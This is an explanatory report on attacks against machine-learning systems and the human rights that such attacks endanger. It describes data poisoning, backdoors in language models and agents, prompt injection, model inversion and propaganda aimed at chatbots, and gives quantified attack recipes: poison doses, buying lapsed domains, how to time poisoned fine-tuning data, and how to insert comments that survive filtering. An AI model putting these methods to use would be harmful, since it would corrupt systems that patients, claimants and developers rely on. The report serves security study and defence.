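# Data poisoning, adversarial attacks and model inversion: how attacks on AI systems harm people's rights

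## How learning systems are attacked and which rights are at stake

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Because these systems learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, they give attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. An attacker can supply false examples, give the system misleading inputs, or ask it questions that reveal what the examples contained. The field is older than today's chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces work on how to mislead spam filters to 2004 and the first known poisoning attack to 2006.

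Attacks on learning systems can affect human rights because public bodies and companies use these systems to make decisions about people. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, lists some of these uses in the explanatory report to its AI treaty: welfare benefits, credit, recruitment, criminal justice, asylum, policing and the selection of what people see online. According to the report, harm in such areas could amount to human rights violations across a whole society.

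### How a model is trained and used

In an invented example, a city office that pays housing benefit holds 40,000 old applications. Each one contains facts about a household (income, rent, number of children) and a caseworker's decision. The office wants a model that predicts whether a new applicant is eligible. The facts are the input, x, and the caseworker's decision is the label, y. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and usually written θ. For any x it returns a score between 0 and 1, f_θ(x), which the office reads as the probability that the applicant qualifies.

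At first the parameters are arbitrary and the scores are worthless. Training improves them with the help of a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on one example. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model that put 0.9 on the right answer incurs a loss of about 0.11, and one that put 0.1 on it incurs about 2.3. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all n examples small:

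L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The computer calculates which small change to each parameter would lower L, makes the change, and repeats this many times. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*, call "learning" a slightly misleading word for this repetitive tuning. Developers hold back part of the data to check that the model works on records it was not trained on.

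Then the office uses the model, which engineers call inference. The parameters stay fixed while the model scores each new application, and a rule, such as approving scores above 0.5, turns the score into a decision or a recommendation. The language models behind chatbots work in much the same way on a far larger scale, with billions of parameters. Their input is a stretch of text, and the label is the next word or fragment of a word.

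The training formula includes no check that labels are true, so a model fits false records as readily as genuine ones. A model also tends to have a lower loss on its training records than on new ones, so its answers can contain information about whose records were used.

### Where attacks enter

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data, the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), so that normal training produces parameters that suit the attacker. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger.

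In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a new input x so that the trained model produces a wrong output, without changing the model's parameters. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Prompt injection also happens while the model is in use. The attacker places text in material that a language model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction.

The last group of attacks uses a finished model to recover information about the people in its training data. Model inversion uses a model's outputs or parameters to infer private attributes or reconstruct private data. Membership inference works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This alone can be revealing if, for example, the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. Training-data extraction gets a generative model to reproduce passages or images from its training data.

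Security engineers classify the damage by whether it affects integrity (outputs are what they should be), availability (the service works when people need it) or confidentiality (secret information is not disclosed). *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) credits these categories to Avizienis and colleagues' work on dependable computing. The table applies them to the benefits office.

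| Attack | Point of entry | What it damages | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Training data | Availability | So many false records that the office has to switch the model off |
| Targeted poisoning | Training data | Integrity | False refusals that turn the model against one district |
| Backdoor | Training data, then the input | Integrity | An odd phrase on the form that brings approval |
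| Evasion | Input at use | Integrity | A doctored scan of a payslip that the model misreads |
| Prompt injection | Text that a language model reads | Integrity, sometimes confidentiality or availability | A hidden sentence in a letter that tells an AI assistant to recommend approval |
| Model inversion | Outputs or parameters | Confidentiality | Inferring an applicant's disability from scores |
| Membership inference | Outputs or parameters | Confidentiality | Confirming that a neighbour once applied |
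| Training-data extraction | Outputs of a generative model | Confidentiality | A chatbot that reproduces a claimant's address |

Vassilev and colleagues observe that indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in routine accuracy figures because it lowers all of them. Targeted poisoning is harder to detect. If it flips 40 decisions in 10,000, accuracy falls by at most 0.4 percentage points, and few offices would investigate such a small drop.

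One family of attack can also make another easier or harder. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, group attacks by whether they run from data to model or from model to data. They cite work in which poisoning made a model more vulnerable to membership inference, and another study in which a backdoor made a model harder to copy by querying it.

### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

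Researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and access. The attacker may want to cause one wrong decision, make the system fail more generally or extract private information. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its answers to queries. Others fall in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's design but not its parameters. An attacker may have access to some of the training records, their labels, the source code, the model itself or the inputs it receives in use, or may only be able to send queries. A backdoor typically requires access to both the training data, to plant it, and the input, to trigger it.

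An attacker may not need white-box access to a city office's model. Such access seems unlikely, and Vassilev and colleagues treat it mainly as a way of testing against the worst case. But an attacker can train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to craft adversarial examples, and then try them on the real target, where they may well work too. Attackers can also query the target directly, and recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

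### The rights

The *European Convention on Human Rights* (1950) is a treaty that binds the Council of Europe's member states, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints under it. Eight of the Convention's guarantees are most directly relevant to attacks on AI.

Article 2 requires the law to protect everyone's life, which corrupted medical information could endanger. Article 5 protects liberty but permits arrest on grounds that include reasonable suspicion of an offence, which a false match from a face recognition system might supply. Article 6 gives people the right to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, both on criminal charges and in disputes over their civil rights, so it would cover manipulated evidence or a manipulated legal research tool.

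Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence. The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for officials, explains that the protection of private life extends to the collection and processing of personal data. Attacks that leak training data therefore fall most naturally under Article 8. Article 10 covers the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information. Article 3 of Protocol No. 1, added to the treaty later, obliges states to hold free elections by secret ballot.

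Two guarantees depend on the others. Article 13 entitles anyone whose Convention rights are violated to an effective remedy before a national authority. Article 14 forbids discrimination, but only in the enjoyment of Convention rights. A claimant who suspects discrimination over housing benefit would therefore have to link the benefit to another guarantee, such as the right to property in Protocol No. 1.

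*The European Convention on Human Rights*, a leaflet for the public from the European Court of Human Rights, gives the prohibition of torture as an example of an absolute right and private life as an example of a right that the law may restrict when this is necessary in a democratic society. Any such restriction needs a basis in law that people can foresee, and it must not be arbitrary. A refusal based on records planted by a stranger would be hard to justify under that standard. This is an inference from general principles, since the Court had not yet addressed AI directly by January 2026, when the handbook appeared.

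The Convention binds states, not private individuals. A hacker who poisons the benefits model probably commits a crime, but a claimant cannot bring a case against the hacker at the European Court of Human Rights. The claimant can complain about the state, which has a duty to protect people as well as a duty not to interfere with their rights. According to the handbook, the authorities must act to prevent harm where they knew or ought to have known of a real risk, and a state may be responsible if it neglected reasonable measures that had a real prospect of changing the outcome. Much therefore depends on what the office knew about such attacks.

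A list of individual rights leaves out some of what is at stake. Leslie and colleagues note that AI can affect democracy and the rule of law in ways that do not fall clearly within any one article. Democracy means that people govern themselves as equals, which requires elections, open argument and information they can rely on. The rule of law means that officials act under known rules that apply to everyone, and that independent courts can hold them to those rules. Suppose someone slants a chatbot's answers about an election very slightly, for millions of readers. The public debate may suffer even though each reader loses almost nothing and hardly any could show that they were a victim, which an individual complaint to the Strasbourg court requires.

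### From attack to harm

In the benefits office example, an attack leads to an injury in five steps: the attacker gains access, the model changes, it produces a wrong output, an official makes a decision based on that output, and a person's rights are harmed. A temporary worker at the firm that digitises the old files adds several hundred false refusals for households in one district, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. The office retrains its model on these files, and the model now gives lower scores to anyone from that district. A mother of two who qualifies for benefits applies and scores 0.3, so the model wrongly recommends refusal. A caseworker with forty files to review follows the recommendation and signs the refusal. The mother loses money the law entitles her to, for a reason linked to her ethnicity, and if nobody can explain the score to her, she may also lack an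 effective remedy. Her rights are harmed only at this last step. An attack on confidentiality follows a different path, because the model discloses information and that disclosure may itself be the injury.

A laboratory experiment usually covers the early links. Researchers assume the attacker has access, build or attack a model, and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended behaviour. Suppose the rate here is 90 per cent, and 90 of 100 targeted applicants score too low. If caseworkers catch a third of the errors, 60 refusals go out. If half of those applicants appeal and win quickly, 30 are left without the benefit. These figures are all invented, and they assume the attacker gained access. How many errors are caught and how many appeals succeed also depend on staffing, law and habit, which the experiment does not measure.

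Professionals who use an attacked system cannot be relied on to prevent the harm. The Council of Europe handbook warns that they may lack the time to question a system's recommendation, or may be reluctant to depart from it.

There is less evidence of attacks outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The incidents they record involve systems that kept updating on whatever the public sent them. In 2016, users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, in less than 24 hours, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to try to skew Gmail's spam filter. Evasion has a longer record, including in the benefits system. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, which several US states used to check the faces of people claiming unemployment benefits, counted more than 80,000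 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. The count does not include how many attempts succeeded, and the attackers aimed to obtain money by fraud, not to deprive claimants of it.

Real attackers also seem to prefer cruder methods than researchers do. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made most of them by cropping, masking or blurring images. Experiments with mathematically optimised attacks may therefore overstate the skill an attacker needs.

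### Harm without an attacker

Most of the known harm that automated systems have done to welfare claimants did not come from attacks. In 2020 the Hague District Court held that SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting possible welfare fraud, and the legislation behind it failed the tests of necessity and proportionality under Article 8. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, civil servants reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores by hand, without any information about why a score was high. According to the Council of Europe handbook, officials in that position tended to fall back on ethnic stereotypes. Neither case was an attack, because nobody set out to make the system fail, and Vassilev and colleagues leave flaws such as inaccuracy out of their taxonomy for the same reason.

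Historical bias and deliberate poisoning can work in almost the same way. When past officials discriminated, their decisions enter the training data as labels, and the model learns to reproduce them just as it would the temporary worker's false refusals. The two differ only in intention, but that changes what a defence has to do. An attacker who learns that an auditor is comparing refusal rates between districts can plant poisoned data that the audit will miss, whereas historical bias does not adapt to the audit. Adaptive attacks have repeatedly defeated defences against evasion. In one study, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences by tailoring their attack to each.

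The applicant gets the same letter whether malice, prejudice or a mistake lies behind it, and she is badly placed to find out which. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes shifted the burden of proof to the authorities when the relevant facts lie wholly or largely within their knowledge, and the handbook suggests that AI cases would arguably qualify. If the burden shifted, an office with no record of where its training data came from would have very little evidence to defend itself with.

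## Backdoors and false medical facts planted in training text

Researchers first poisoned small classifiers. In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed that a single well-placed false example could sharply raise the error rate of a system that read handwritten digits. Five years later Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg brought backdoors to image recognition in *BadNets*. Their road-sign classifier worked normally until a small sticker appeared on a stop sign, which it then classified as a speed-limit sign. Both attacks required access to the training data or the training process. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, showed how an outsider could poison training data cheaply. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy lapsed domains on the list and put new content there. About 60 US dollars would have bought control of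 0.01 per cent of one such dataset. Carlini and colleagues also argued that well-timed edits could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the Wikipedia text that ends up in a training set.

Developers train language models on far more web text than they can read. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text mostly from the public web. The developer then turns the model into an assistant by training it on smaller, more selective datasets, in stages called post-training. Political propagandists can exploit the openness of pretraining, and some artists poison their own images to deter copying. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor or a medical falsehood needs to know how much text it takes.

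### The 250-document result

Researchers used to describe how much training text an attacker controls as a percentage. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, assumed control of 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, large models look fairly safe, because even a tiny percentage of their training text is more than most attackers could write and place. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong for the backdoors they tried.

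The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had identified as an efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained each resulting setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

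The planted behaviour was deliberately harmless. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. An attacker might use such a backdoor to make a chatbot useless on a chosen subject, but the team chose it largely because they could measure it straight after pretraining.

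Their measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 20 equally likely options. Fluent prose scores low, and random tokens score very high. The team had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the scores. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had visibly deteriorated by then.

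The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard 12 billion training tokens and about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion. The poison was more than twenty times as diluted in the largest model, but this dilution had no visible effect on the outcome.

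It is not fully clear why dilution matters so little. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of training steps that include poison. Models train on small batches of text, and each batch with a poisoned document strengthens the link between trigger and gibberish. Clean text never contains the trigger, so it presumably does little to undo the link. The team also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the share of poison from 0.1 to 5 per cent and found similar success rates after the same number of poisoned samples.

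The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a post-training stage in which developers train on example questions and answers. Using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the team gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same language-switching backdoor. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the attack success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these runs:

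attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples in it. Solving for β shows that an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 than in one of 1,000 to reach the same success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that many other equations would fit about as well, so the formula is best read as a sign that the attack's success depends only weakly on n.

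These experiments do not demonstrate a complete attack on a product. The team did not test whether the 250-document backdoor survives realistic post-training, and some backdoors may not. When they kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They also imitated safety training by fine-tuning on German questions with English answers. The backdoor's success rate then fell almost to zero in Pythia, and to below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo after about 100 such examples. This probably overstates how well the defence works, because the team knew which behaviour to train against, and a developer unaware of a backdoor would not.

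### Agents that run an attacker's command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining to a working agent. An agent is a language model that can take actions by using tools. Theirs typed commands for a computer to carry out, such as finding or moving files. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so one memorised command gives continuing control over what happens on the victim's machine.

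The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. All later training used clean data and had three stages: example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice on command-line tasks with checkable results. One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's staff might type in a normal request.

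With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command for 92.7 per cent of test requests after all the clean training. The rate was 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion. A request counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, which raises the rates. Hu and colleagues justify this measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. On a single attempt, the rates were 50.9, 10.9 and 0.7 per cent respectively. If every request to the largest agent had the same 50.9 per cent chance each time, 32 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success, so the trigger must have had almost no effect on the remaining 7 per cent or so of requests. At 1.7 billion parameters, three training runs that differed only in their random starting points gave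 rates ranging from 24 to 84 per cent.

The 92.7 per cent success rate came from ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Imitation conversations, in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant answers with the command, gave only 3.2 per cent at the largest model size. Hu and colleagues think that conversations teach a pattern of response that later training easily overwrites, whereas documents teach something closer to a belief, which clean examples never contradict. The largest model produced the command for about 30 per cent of requests straight after pretraining, and for 92 per cent after clean training had taught it the format of a conversation.

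Ordinary tests would not have exposed the problem. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3 per cent for a clean model, and did about as well as the clean model on command-line tasks. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

A social services department that let such an agent work on its files could lose control of its clients' records, which would engage the right to private life under Article 8. In the experiment, the agents produced the command, and a second AI model judged that 98.5 per cent of the commands it checked would have worked, but the experiment involved no real servers, files or victims.

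### Does the number of documents matter, or the share?

Hu and colleagues' main experiment cannot contradict the fixed-count finding, although they state their budget as a percentage. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1 per cent meant 100 million tokens of poison at each size. Since neither the number nor the share of poisoned tokens changed between models, the rise from 13.1 to 92.7 per cent reflects the size of the model.

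The runs with less poison are more informative. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter agent after all training. A request again counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. The last row is an average of three runs, and the others are single runs. The token counts are calculated from the percentages, which imply short documents of about 200 tokens.

| Poisoned documents | Approximate tokens | Share of training text | Trigger | Success rate |
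|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | File path | 0% |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | Rare string | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | Rare string | 20.0% |
| About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | File path | 92.7% |

In five runs across the three model sizes, each with 250 documents, no agent produced the command. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because these documents are short and 250 of them contain only about an eighth as much text as the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But 2,500 of them contain slightly more text than Souly's 250, and they had very little effect.

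Both findings can be true. For a given behaviour and training procedure, the number of documents an attacker needs may stay roughly constant as the dataset grows, but it can differ enormously between behaviours. Making a model produce gibberish, measured straight after pretraining, took between 100 and 250 documents. A precise command that had to survive three stages of clean training took far more than 2,500 to work reliably. It is still unknown whether the number stays constant for such commands. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the agent with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens, reached 20.8 per cent, while the larger one, trained on 100 billion tokens, reached 0.8 per cent. Dilution or chance could explain the gap, since there was only one run of each.

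Whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data matters most for the largest models. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens. An attacker might still succeed with the half a million short documents in the last row if the number is what matters, but would need 50 million if it is the share.

### How much planted text reaches a training set

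The number of poisoned documents in a training set doesn't show how hard it is to get them there. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates this difficulty for comments under web pages, where anyone can add text to a site they do not own. The researchers took saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, replaced genuine comments with poisoned ones, and put the pages through the cleaning process of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. They did not post anything on real sites.

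The estimate multiplies three probabilities. The team detected comments on 3.4 per cent of the 181,857 pages they scanned. When software converted those pages to plain text, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived. Of the pages still carrying poison, 5.5 per cent passed the filters for format, language and quality:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. But by the same arithmetic, half a million poisoned documents would take about 385 million attempts. Even the attacker who wants only 250 may need more attempts than estimated, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, far less than the 1,680 tokens of the documents that produced gibberish, and real sites may block bots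 in ways that a saved page does not reveal.

Graf and colleagues then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, with two vaccine makers among the pairs. At a dose of 0.1 per cent, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning shrank the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Less of the effect tended to survive in larger models, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found for commands. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain this firmly, but the trigger may be part of the reason. Clean examples about products and safety can push a general bias back towards normal, but they hardly affect a response that depends on a trigger they never contain.

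### False medical facts

A fluent false claim about a vaccine is harder for readers to spot than gibberish, and it needs no trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of attack on The Pile, a popular training dataset that includes medical literature. They replaced a small part of the dataset with false articles written by AI and trained models on the result.

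In the run with the smallest dose, vaccine misinformation replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this took 2,000 articles, which the team generated for 5 US dollars. Clinicians checked the models' answers for medically harmful content, which increased by 4.8 per cent. Carew's digest for doctors gives a P value of 0.038, meaning that if the poison had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about four times in a hundred. This is moderate evidence of a small effect, and Carew adds that it comes from a single training dataset. According to TechSpot, the poisoned models also produced more harmful answers on medical subjects that the attack had not targeted.

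Alber and colleagues calculated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would require 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They multiplied the number of articles by twenty because the dataset was twenty times as large. If the fixed-count finding applied to false facts, this increase would be unnecessary. It may not apply, because a backdoor's trigger appears nowhere in clean text, whereas any large dataset contains a lot of accurate writing about vaccines. More of that writing should make the model less likely to learn the falsehoods.

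The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the standard benchmarks for medical language models. The most likely reason is that these benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice exam questions drawn from the whole of medicine, so few questions concern the subject of the attack, and answering them is a different task from writing advice to a patient. A hospital that compared two models by their benchmark scores would have had no reason to avoid the poisoned one.

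The team therefore built a check on what a model writes. A knowledge graph is a database of facts in the form of linked pairs, such as a drug and a disease it treats. The checker compares the medical claims in an answer with these links and flags the ones it cannot match. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. F1 combines the share of harmful content that a checker catches (recall, R) with the share of its warnings that are correct (precision, P):

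F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 score of 0.857 and recall of 0.919 imply a precision of about 0.80. For every 100 harmful passages, the checker would catch 92, miss 8 and raise about 23 false alarms. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of warnings in everyday use, where harmful answers are rarer than in a test set. The knowledge graph also needs regular updates, because the checker would treat a sound new treatment as an error until someone added it. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, says the check works with any model and runs on ordinary computers in nearly real time.

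Chatbots have repeated planted medical claims outside the laboratory, though not necessarily because their training data was poisoned. In early 2024, Almira Thunström of the University of Gothenburg uploaded two fake studies of an invented eye condition, "bixonimania", to a preprint server, deliberately including signs that they were fake. According to Kumar (2026), *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot*, every major chatbot treated the condition as real. However, a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a claim from a page it has just retrieved, even if its parameters contain no trace of that claim. Patients get the same wrong answer either way, but cleaning the training data would prevent it only when the claim was learned in training.

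### From a false answer to an injured patient

Suppose a poisoned chatbot tells a father that a measles vaccine is more dangerous than the disease. He cancels his daughter's appointment, and she falls seriously ill the following winter. Or suppose a hospital doctor asks an assistant about two drugs, is confidently but wrongly reassured, and prescribes both. In the second example, a trained person can check the answer before it causes harm. Carew uses medical AI tools to supplement conventional reference works and stays critical of their answers, a habit that would catch the error. The father has no such training, and the chatbot may be the only source he consults.

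Either case would involve the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention if the patient died or nearly died. Proving that a state had violated that right would be difficult. In *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that a medical error does not by itself make the state responsible if it has made adequate provision for high professional standards and the protection of patients' lives. The claim would therefore have to concern regulation, such as whether the authorities required hospitals to test these systems for more than exam knowledge. The Convention contains no general right to health care, but Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises a right to the highest attainable standard of health. A public health service that relied on corrupted advice would be failing to provide that standard.

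Article 2 also requires an effective way of finding out why a patient died, and poisoning could make that harder. Abtahi, in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), imagines an insider who adds 250 manipulated images to a million chest scans, so that a hospital network's software misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. The errors resemble existing inequalities in care, so nobody suspects an attack for years. Abtahi estimates that detecting medical poisoning would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and argues that privacy law can slow detection further by restricting comparisons across patients and hospitals. If so, privacy rules that protect patients under Article 8 would sometimes make it harder to protect their lives.

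The scenario is hypothetical, and the delays are estimates. Abtahi also treats it as established that the success of poisoning does not depend on dataset size in medical AI generally, whereas Souly and colleagues tested language models. In their study of medical text, Alber and colleagues counted harmful answers but did not follow patients who acted on them, so the link from those answers to injury is an inference.

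### Defences

Developers can screen text by its source before they examine its content. Graf and colleagues propose separating comments from the main text of a page and either dropping them or filtering them more strictly, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing successive copies of a page to find text that appeared between crawls. Website owners can also help, and because WordPress runs on about 85 per cent of the pages with comments, a change to its settings could protect many sites at once. However, measures against comments would also give genuine public discussion less weight in training. Speakers of smaller languages would face a harder choice, because an attacker needs less text to dominate what exists in their language and developers have less text they can afford to discard.

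Filters that judge the content of a document have so far not helped much. In Graf and colleagues' test, 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments passed, against 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments, so the filters barely told them apart. These filters are designed to remove badly written text, and poison can be well written. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document to stop an attack that uses only a small number of them. If a new filter removed 99 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 to survive would have to get 25,000 as far as the filter. That hundredfold increase may deter a lone vandal but would probably not stop a government.

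Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims in poisoned text meant to change what a model states as fact. Rewriting would thus help against the kind of document that Souly and colleagues planted, but much less against false medical claims, which remain false when accurately paraphrased.

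Post-training on clean data does not reliably remove the effects of poisoning. It nearly erased the language-switching backdoor in Pythia and most of the bias in Graf and colleagues' larger models, but the malicious command in Hu and colleagues' agents survived three stages of it. Post-training data may also be poisoned, because developers often obtain it from outside contractors, whom Souly and colleagues note an attacker could infiltrate. Their fine-tuning experiments suggest that the timing of the poisoned examples matters. When these were concentrated at the start, their effect faded almost completely once the model had trained on enough clean examples. When they were placed at the end, 100 or more worked well unless the developer had lowered the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, towards the close of training. Spreading them evenly through the data was the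 most effective. An attacker with access to several stages could presumably renew a backdoor after each round of cleaning, so a developer who screens only the web text leaves the later datasets exposed.

A hospital that buys a finished model controls none of this, but it can limit what the model does. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating agents from the rest of the computer system, granting them only the permissions they need, and requiring a person to confirm risky operations. A rule against running downloaded programs would block the command they planted, whatever triggered it. For medical advice, where the text itself causes the harm, the hospital would need a content check, such as the knowledge graph, and clinicians with enough time to investigate its warnings.

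## Propaganda websites and the answers of chatbots

Chatbots may have picked up the invented eye disease bixonimania in training or from a web search. The same uncertainty exists on a far larger scale with the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, and researchers disagree about how much the network influences chatbots' answers.

### The Pravda network

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. A year later, the network had grown to about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The Pravda sites copy and translate material from Russian state media,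 officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and produce no journalism of their own.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, found that the network published an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or roughly 3.6 million a year. Very few people read them. One of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers.

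From this mismatch, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) concluded that the network appears to exist to flood language models with pro-Kremlin text, a tactic the group calls "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, had told a meeting there a month earlier that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Dougan has his own fake news sites, so his boast is weak evidence of what TigerWeb intends. The network may also publish millions of articles to impress its funders. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Although the motive remains uncertain, researchers can still measure the effect.

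### Training and retrieval

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers through training or retrieval. If a developer trains a model on propaganda, it changes the model's parameters, as the false vaccine articles did in the medical experiment. In retrieval, the parameters stay the same. When someone asks about a recent event, the chatbot's software turns the question into a search query, receives a ranked list of pages and copies passages from some of them into the model's input. The model then writes an answer based on that input. A propagandist can poison these sources by publishing a false claim that looks relevant, without hiding an instruction in the page.

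A simple way to test whether a chatbot's false claim comes from a retrieved web page is to ask the same question with web search on and off. If the claim appears only with search on, a retrieved page is the likely cause. Citations also help identify the source, but chatbots sometimes cite pages that contradict their own answers.

Whether a model was trained on propaganda is harder to test, because most developers do not publish their training data. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) found that Common Crawl, a public web archive, held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab also gave an open model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening sentences of known articles to see whether the model would complete them. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost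 word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023.

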